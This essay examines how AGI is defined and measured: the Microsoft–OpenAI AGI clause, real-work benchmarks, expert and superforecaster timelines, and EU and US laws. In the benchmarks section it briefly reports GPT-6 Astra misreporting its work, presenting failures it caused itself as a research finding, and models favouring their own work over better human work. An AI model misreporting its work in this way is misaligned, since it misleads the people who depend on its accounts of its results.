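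The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. That was a risky reason to accept the provision, since a vague term can come to apply without an extraordinary technical advance, particularly if the other party decides when it applies.

By late 2023, OpenAI was saying that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had "attained AGI," as VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system that the board had determined to be AGI.

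The two companies had by then added a financial condition, although the public didn't learn of it until December 2024. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's account of a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the requirement to outperform people. *Wired* reported in June 2025 that Microsoft had to approve any claim to have met the profit condition, but OpenAI's board could still declare AGI by itself under the charter's definition.

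Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* argues that the profit condition favoured Microsoft. OpenAI was on track for about $4 billion of revenue in 2024, so making $100 billion in profit would have taken 25 years at that rate even with no costs. OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. But the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have been able to meet the condition with a forecast instead of its accounts.

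Profit is a poor measure of generality. A company can make large profits without AGI, as Google's parent company, Alphabet, did in 2024, when it made about $100 billion, mostly from advertising. And a system that could do most work might earn very little if several competitors had one too.

By 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause. On 11 September, Microsoft (2025) announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and a binding agreement followed on 28 October.

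Under the October terms, as OpenAI (2025) described them, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. AGI would also have smaller contractual consequences than before, because Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, including those developed after AGI. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

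The earlier terms lasted two more months, until OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress."

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | None |
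| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone. Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it the same way, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. The inference is safe for the revenue share, but it isn't public whether the full contract still uses the term for something else, such as the research methods.

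AGI may have stopped being a contractual trigger for reasons that had little to do with its definition. According to Directions on Microsoft, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI under an earlier agreement that Microsoft hinted it might dispute. The April terms let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that AGI had arrived, but by then the revenue share no longer depended on AGI.

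### What a drafter can learn from the case

Under the original terms, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI stood to gain a great deal from deciding that it had, because this would have kept its most valuable technology from Microsoft. The 2025 panel reduced this conflict of interest, but both companies still have incentives to favor one answer. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts Microsoft's reported share of OpenAI's revenue at roughly 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, each year's delay in verifying AGI would be worth about $10 billion to Microsoft.

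With that much at stake, both companies would care a great deal about who sat on the panel, but Transformer found it unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. A drafter would need to settle who appoints the members, what happens if they split evenly, how long they have to decide and whether anyone can appeal. In the October announcement, the panel verifies a declaration that OpenAI has already made, so Microsoft apparently couldn't start the process itself.

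Microsoft would usually have preferred that AGI not be declared, but the October terms gave it a reason to want a declaration. They limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it developed AGI with OpenAI's technology before a declaration, and a declaration would apparently have lifted that limit. Predicting which outcome each company would want therefore requires reading every clause that mentions AGI.

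The announcement also tied different rights to different events. Exclusivity lasted "until Artificial General Intelligence," the revenue share until the panel verified AGI, and the limits on computing power until somebody declared it. These events could be months apart. The full contract may define each one, but a contract that copied only the public wording would leave room for a dispute over when each right ended.

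An auditor can check profits, as long as the clause refers to past profits and not to an ability to earn them. A definition based on work needs more detail before anyone can check it. For example, a contract could require one system to beat the median worker in jobs that made up half of US wages in 2025. It could have employers grade the results without knowing whether a person or the system did the work, and cap human supervision at an hour a week. This would be expensive to test, and people could still argue about the evidence, but not about the meaning of "most."

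A contract often doesn't need to refer to AGI. Thurrott makes this point about the $100 billion condition, arguing that the companies could have tied their partnership directly to profits. The April terms are close to that suggestion, using a date and a cap, neither of which requires a panel.

But a date serves only part of the original clause's purpose. Under the clause, a commercial partner's rights would not extend to AGI, which fitted OpenAI's stated mission of developing AGI for everyone's benefit. The companies had largely abandoned that protection in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's licence to cover models developed after AGI. After that, the clause mostly determined when payments and exclusive rights would end.

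Both chief executives were sceptical of the term by then. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Nadella had objected to companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would rather aim for an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and define what counted as one when the time came. Leaving the definition until later may suit a research goal, but it would not work in a contract, because one side could choose the definition after seeing the result.

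### How 2026 systems do at real work

A panel applying the charter's definition at the end of 2026 would want evidence from real jobs. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They scored each result against the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

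The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues call this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the work, since the models may have met the easier criteria. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

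In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people. A panel that relied on benchmarks alone would have missed the 17-point gap between the top two, because they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

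Epoch's tasks come from a single small organisation that studies AI, so they can't represent the whole economy. The selection also understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps a test useful for tracking progress but guarantees a low count of tasks AI can take over.

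Freelance projects cover a wider range of work and can be judged by whether a client would pay for the result. The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. Scale AI, which helped create the index, reported that the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720, about 1.2% of their total value of more than $140,000. Nearly half of the failed submissions were below professional quality, and over a third were incomplete or unusable, with truncated videos or empty folders. These results are too old to show what the models of late 2026 can do.

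Upwork, a freelance marketplace, tested AI agents on 322 jobs that clients had already accepted from human freelancers. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, experts wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job, and a job could count as complete only if the agent met all the critical ones. This is stricter than averaging scores and closer to how clients behave, since a shop has no use for a website that meets nine criteria out of ten but can't take payments.

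In newer tests, the best systems have moved far ahead of the rest. ORGWorld puts models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. An employee who failed to complete three days in ten would soon lose the job, but the top two scores are high for work with so little supervision.

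On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well AI models use ordinary computer programs, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. An employer may value the time saved as much as the extra tasks completed.

None of these tests measures a share of the economy, and some are deliberately not designed to. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because the most capable models are too expensive for many kinds of work, and they left out government and real estate on purpose. This makes sense for tracking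 the models' most valuable uses, but a panel deciding whether a model can do "most economically valuable work" would need to see results on the ordinary jobs they omit.

Even a broad selection of tasks leaves out much of what makes up a job. A test usually supplies a written brief and ends when the system hands in its work, but an employee may have to work out what the client really wants and deal with complaints a month later. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI under a definition limited to intellectual tasks at a computer, but points out that this definition excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

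The broadest evidence has the same limit. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks drawn from O\*NET. They found that AI was improving steadily across many kinds of work instead of suddenly mastering a few. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. If such tasks made up 40% of paid hours, a system could score perfectly on all of them and still not outperform people at most work.

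## How wording changes surveys and forecasts

The definition of AGI also affects when people expect it to arrive. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. It worded the question in two ways that seem to describe the same event, and the answers were 69 years apart.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Random subsets of these researchers answered each of the two main questions:

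- When will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? (1,714 answers)
- When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? (774 answers)

For both questions, respondents had to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. They also had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

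Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The gap had already appeared in 2016, when 352 researchers answered the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give figures for all three rounds in the 2025 journal version of the later paper.

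| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both the order of the dates and the size of the gap between them are odd. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. A consistent forecaster would therefore put the date for occupations no later than the date for tasks.

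The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers, so the averaging didn't create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Others, asked for the chance that it would happen within 20 years, gave medians of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

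Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference seems too small to explain a gap of seven decades, unless many researchers thought a disaster was likely. Respondents may also have read "occupation" as including physical work and "task" as excluding it, or they may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, even though they were told not to.

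Another part of the survey allows a rough check on whether physical work explains most of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named one that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. If they had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they should have named plumbers and electricians. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77. Some people may simply have thought of their own jobs, but this is still evidence against the explanation.

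The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents in the occupations group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be automated last. They had therefore just been thinking about the hardest occupation, which sets the date for "every" occupation. People who read only "every task" may have pictured typical tasks. Nobody has tested this explanation, but an easy experiment would be to ask about a hard task first and see whether the date for tasks moves.

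Forecasts depend on how the question is asked as well as on how AGI is defined. For the question about tasks, respondents who chose a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who chose a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Both groups were given the same definition, so a difference of a decade or so between two surveys may have nothing to do with how each one defines AGI. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is much too large to explain this way.

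Adamczewski found that other people report the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations. He recommends combining the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This prevents anyone from choosing the more convenient date. But 2073 corresponds to neither wording, so readers can't use it to learn when researchers expect machines to meet a particular definition.

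These forecasts are now more than three years old. Grace wrote in *FAQ* (October 2025) that she had run another round in 2024 and that results were "coming soon." AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026.

### AI that beats professionals in every desk job

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a more detailed definition. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters." Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

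Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the arrival of a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

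The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates are conditional. Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median estimate was 80% in both groups. Panellists then gave a year on the assumption that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100.

The date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and in that case a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. Experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, again assuming it arrives this century, which makes the overall chance by then about 60%. These figures are approximate because medians from a group of people don't multiply exactly.

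If the definition says "every", a system misses the milestone by falling short in a single occupation. Suppose there were 300 mainly non-physical occupations and a system had a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each. If those chances were independent, it would have only about a 5% chance of meeting the standard in all of them. In practice the chances are correlated, because a better model usually improves at many jobs at once, but a few difficult occupations could still delay the milestone by years.

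Summarising this definition can easily weaken it. A footnote to the institute's own article describes the milestone as beating top human performance on "the vast majority of non-physical work tasks." This version compares the system with top human performance rather than the 90th percentile, but drops the requirement to succeed in every occupation, so a system could meet either version without meeting the other.

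Using the panel as judge adds another difficulty, because forecasting what people will say differs from forecasting what will happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises how the institute reported an earlier question about the speed of AI progress by 2030. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description, which isn't the probability of rapid progress. For example, someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they see almost no chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will recognise AGI, although they may do so years late.

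The panel's dates may also be too late because forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did so by less. In the institute's survey, for example, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR estimated that one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. But progress on software tasks is a poor guide to a milestone that depends on the occupation where AI improves most slowly.

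### With and without a robot

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about AGI, each with well over a thousand forecasters. Each question requires a single unified system to meet all of its criteria. The weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), involves no physical work. The stronger one does, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces its criteria for a prediction market.

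| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do the tasks? | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Answer exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each and 90% on average |
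| Another skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions |
| Median date, mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

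Both questions were still open in mid-2026, and their medians were three years and two months apart. In late October 2025 the gap had been five years and eight months, with the weaker question's median at October 2027 and the stronger question's at June 2033. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the stronger question's median moved earlier. That median had been January 2032 in December 2024, according to Metaculus, and was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

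The robot requirement probably explains much of the remaining gap, but the dates alone don't show how much. Leading models already do very well on exam questions and programming problems, so the main added difficulties in the stronger question are the model car and the longer Turing test. The robot requirement would account for the whole gap if forecasters expected a system to meet all the other requirements by September 2027, but for less than two years of it if they expected that only in 2029.

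The requirement that a robot assemble a model car could account for more than the whole gap. Without it, the stronger question might resolve before the weaker one, which has obstacles of its own. A company that trains a model on much of the internet can hardly show that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams, and few developers have a reason to arrange a test on a 1984 video game. Forecasters may therefore expect the weaker question to stay open after systems have the abilities it was meant to detect.

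The gap between the forecasts for the two questions can't simply be divided into a part due to the robot requirement and a part due to the conversation requirement. If each had an independent 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of both would be 25%, so the median date for meeting both would be later than for either alone. Asking the same forecasters the stronger question again without the model car task would measure the robot requirement's effect.

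A physical requirement doesn't always make a definition harder to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone excludes physical work, yet its median dates are 17 to 20 years later than the median for the Metaculus question that requires a robot to assemble a model car. Different people made the two sets of forecasts, which may explain part of the gap, but assembling one model car is also much less demanding than outperforming nine in ten professionals in every desk job.

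### Writing a question that someone can answer

State of AI Report (2026), an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, includes a prediction that reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody will be able to grade it without a definition of AGI. The review grades its past predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten. According to Lee, the review checks every condition in a prediction that has several, but this one has no conditions to check. The deadline is also unclear, because the predictions cover the 12 months from October 2026 but "2027" could extend to December 2027.

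Anyone reading or writing a forecast about AGI can go through six choices in order:

1. Fix the set of tasks, or a method for drawing them. In the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the tasks were those in the O\*NET database of occupations.
2. Name the comparison group and the year. The 2019 survey used the median person paid to do each task in 2019, so later changes in the workforce wouldn't move the standard.
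3. Set the threshold, including the share of tasks that the system may fail. The 2019 survey required success on more than 90%.
4. Limit the cost. AI Impacts required machines to be cheaper than people, while the Forecasting Research Institute allows them to cost five times as much.
5. Specify the evidence, and check that somebody is likely to produce it. The Loebner contest named in the weaker Metaculus question no longer takes place.
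6. Name the judge and a date for the ruling.

The prediction "AGI 2027" leaves all six open. One possible replacement is:

A forecasting question could ask whether a single AI product on public sale by 31 December 2027 will match or beat the median professional in at least 45 of 50 desk occupations. On 1 July 2027 the organisers draw the 50 occupations at random from those in O\*NET that people can do entirely at a computer, and employers supply 20 typical tasks for each. Ten people per occupation, each with at least three years' experience, do the tasks with their usual software. To count as matching the median professional in an occupation, the product must equal or exceed the median of the ten on at least 18 of the 20 tasks without human help. Running the product must cost no more than paying the median professional for the same tasks. Employers grade the work without knowing who or what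 did it, and the organisers publish the grades. Three judges with no financial stake in AI, named before forecasting opens, rule by majority by 30 June 2028. If the test doesn't take place, the question is void.

The last sentence matters because the test would be expensive. The professionals alone would have to complete 10,000 pieces of work. If a cancelled test counted as "no," forecasters would have to predict whether anyone would pay for it, and a low probability might reflect doubts about funding rather than about AI.

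The result also depends partly on luck, because the occupations are drawn at random. A product that could meet the standard in 85% of eligible occupations would still have about a 22% chance of meeting it in at least 45 of the 50 drawn. A larger sample would reduce that chance but cost more.

The question uses one of many definitions of AGI, and people who use another can change the relevant line. Replacing the median with the 90th percentile and requiring all 50 occupations would bring the question close to the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone. Including physical occupations would bring it closer to the strong reading of ISO/IEC 22989, but the organisers would then have to specify which robots the product may use.

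## When laws and researchers use another term

A forecaster can make a vague question about AGI precise by stating one definition. Other people avoid the term. Amodei writes about "powerful AI," and Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue superhuman adaptable intelligence instead. Most laws on advanced AI don't mention AGI either, although a few bills in the US Congress define it or the related term "superintelligence."

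### The case against AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder for AI researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI worsens all of them:

- Illusion of consensus: people who use the same word assume they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical priorities.
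- Goal lottery: a goal becomes popular because of money, circumstances or luck.
- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalized exclusion: people with relevant knowledge, or a stake in the result, have no say in the goals.

A news story about progress towards AGI can create an illusion of consensus if it doesn't define the term. One reader may picture a system that earns $100 billion, and another a system that learns like a child. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that a shared word can hide this disagreement, but they don't think disagreement is bad in itself. They point out that people also disagree about what privacy means, which helps the concept adapt to new technology.

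Their example of bad science is a 2022 paper that called a model's ability to link objects with their visual context evidence of "imagination." The everyday word made the result sound important, but it was unclear whether the model had anything like human imagination. The term "AGI" makes the same mistake easy, because without a definition almost any impressive result can count as a step towards it.

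They argue that Legg and Hutter wrongly treat their measure of universal intelligence as value-neutral. Giving more weight to simple environments may suit a theory of all possible agents, but it is still a choice about which successes matter.

As an example of the goal lottery, they cite the decades when few researchers worked on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, while industry invested heavily in expert systems. A field that unites behind one approach can neglect a better one. But the example also supports the other side, because DeepMind and OpenAI were both pursuing AGI when they did much to turn deep learning into general systems.

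Generality debt takes its name from "technical debt," the future work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it. A system that is supposed to do anything has no particular conditions of use, so its developer can skip this testing and leave a hospital or a school to discover what the system does badly.

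Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a wider variety of goals and approaches, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people AI affects. For example, companies and governments could spread computing power more evenly among different kinds of research. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is even vaguer than AGI, which conflicts with their call for specificity. They reply that researchers already have good methods for finding out whether a technology meets people's needs.

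Several of the traps would exist even without the idea of AGI. Researchers also chase records on narrow benchmarks, because records bring money and prestige. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes such problems worse. They support this mostly with examples and don't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't.

They also consider whether a better definition would be enough, and credit Morris and colleagues with bringing disagreements into the open. They reject this solution partly because people tend to adopt AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They add that the word now has so many utopian and dystopian associations that careful researchers can't control how others use it. This second point seems right, since few people who read a headline about AGI will look up which percentile of which comparison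 group the term refers to.

### Arguing about the destination on arrival

A term can be vague and still indicate a general direction. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area, where the exact destination starts to matter only as the driver gets close. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, makes the same argument about a holiday in New York. The travellers easily agree to buy plane tickets, but later argue over whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and which show to see. The post takes the amount people now argue over whether AGI has arrived as evidence that it must be close.

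The term "artificial general intelligence" used to cause less trouble. Gubrud and Voss meant different things by it, but in 2002 no system was close to meeting either definition, so people could work towards both without choosing between them.

The inference that AGI must be close is weaker. One commenter replied that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, which doesn't make it imminent. This is a good objection to treating any dispute over meaning as a sign that something is near, but the dispute over AGI has changed since 2002. Agüera y Arcas and Marcus can now watch the same model do the same tasks and still disagree about whether it is AGI, which was not true of any system then. Their disagreement suggests that AI has met some definitions, though it doesn't show that the others are near. Forecasts made in mid-2026 put two milestones for AGI more than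 twenty years apart.

Helen Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026) starts from a similar picture and concludes that people should drop the term. Toner served on the OpenAI board that was supposed to determine when the company had attained AGI. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings, which gave people a direction when it was distant but no longer does now that AI systems are inside it. She blames uneven progress in AI. If AI had advanced evenly, it might have met the various definitions at about the same time.

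Toner prefers to name the specific change a speaker means. For example, AI that does AI research without people could speed up progress, while AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips could survive without them. Someone planning for the first change would watch research laboratories, but planning for the second would also require watching factories and power stations.

Irving's comparison doesn't really conflict with this advice, because travellers need an address once they reach the city. The LessWrong post itself ends by calling for more precise definitions. The comparison also doesn't resolve the complaint about the goal lottery, which is that the travellers never discussed whether New York was the right place to go.

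### The EU's "general-purpose AI model"

Toner jokes that people could have retired "AGI" after ChatGPT but instead invented the nearly identical "general-purpose artificial intelligence." The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a version of the newer term. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality," can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

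The EU definition is very close to the broad reading of ISO/IEC 22989. "Wide range" means much the same as "broad range," and "competently" is hardly more exact than "satisfactory." Neither definition compares the technology with people or requires it to do physical tasks. Yet the EU applies its wording to products already on sale, while ISO calls AGI "purely speculative" on its public web page.

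The Act's definition covers a model, as does the draft ISO entry for "foundation model," whereas AGI in the ISO vocabulary is a whole system. But the Act also defines a "general-purpose AI system," which contains such a model and can serve "a variety of purposes." A chatbot such as ChatGPT fits that definition and also seems to fit ISO's definition of AGI.

The phrase "a wide range" would be too vague for a company trying to work out whether it has legal duties. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a provisional test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The original wording still applies in unusual cases. For example, a model above that threshold that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, because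 its range of tasks is too narrow.

The Act imposes stricter duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." A model can fall into this category by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Comparing models with each other avoids the question of which humans to compare them with, and it means the standard rises as the technology improves.

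The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold based on other criteria, such as how well it learns new tasks and how many businesses use it.

### Computing power and revenue in state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the models and developers it covers by generality, training computation and revenue. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but only the large ones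 must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and follows a similar approach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Outside the United States, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also ties some of its safety duties to the computing power used in training.

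Nobody has to decide whether a model is AGI to apply these laws. A company knows its revenue and can estimate the operations before it starts training. A common rule of thumb is:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 limit. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26, just over the limit. Users would be unlikely to notice a difference between the two models, but only the second would be a frontier model.

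Any numerical limit produces close cases like this. A more serious problem is that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. If that number halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model that had taken 10^26 operations with 1.25 × 10^25, which is far below the American limit but still above the EU's 10^25.

Legislators know about this weakness. According to the findings in one bill before the Illinois General Assembly, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require further legislation. California's SB 53 includes the same warning and requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

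A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly covers a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. The two limits coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computing becomes cheaper than that, developers reach the operations limit first and the cost limit has no additional effect. The bill would also shield developers from liability in some circumstances, so a company might want its model to qualify, even though companies have a reason to stay below limits that bring duties.

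A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would not count as a large frontier developer under California law, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The better justification for a revenue limit is that large companies can afford to comply.

### Bills that define AGI or superintelligence

*S. 2604* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Mike Rounds, does define artificial general intelligence. Its definition covers systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks," and contrasts them with narrow AI. This falls between the two ISO readings, because "most" requires more than a broad range but less than every task, and "cognitive" excludes physical work. The word "potential" also loosens the definition, which could cover a system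 that doesn't yet have these abilities.

Rounds wanted a committee in the Defense Department to study AGI. Congress created one in December 2025 through the annual defence act, but renamed it from the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee to the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and left out the definition of AGI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), still uses "artificial general intelligence" four times.

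The section requires the committee to prepare a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. Congress apparently assumed that AGI did not exist at the end of 2025. If chatbots already satisfy the broad definition, Congress must have meant something narrower. The committee has to report by 31 January 2027, and its members will need to choose a definition before they can assess how close an adversary is to AGI. Other provisions may also adopt the term. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists proposals to add AGI to the annual report on China's military and to the duties of the Defense Department's chief AI officer.

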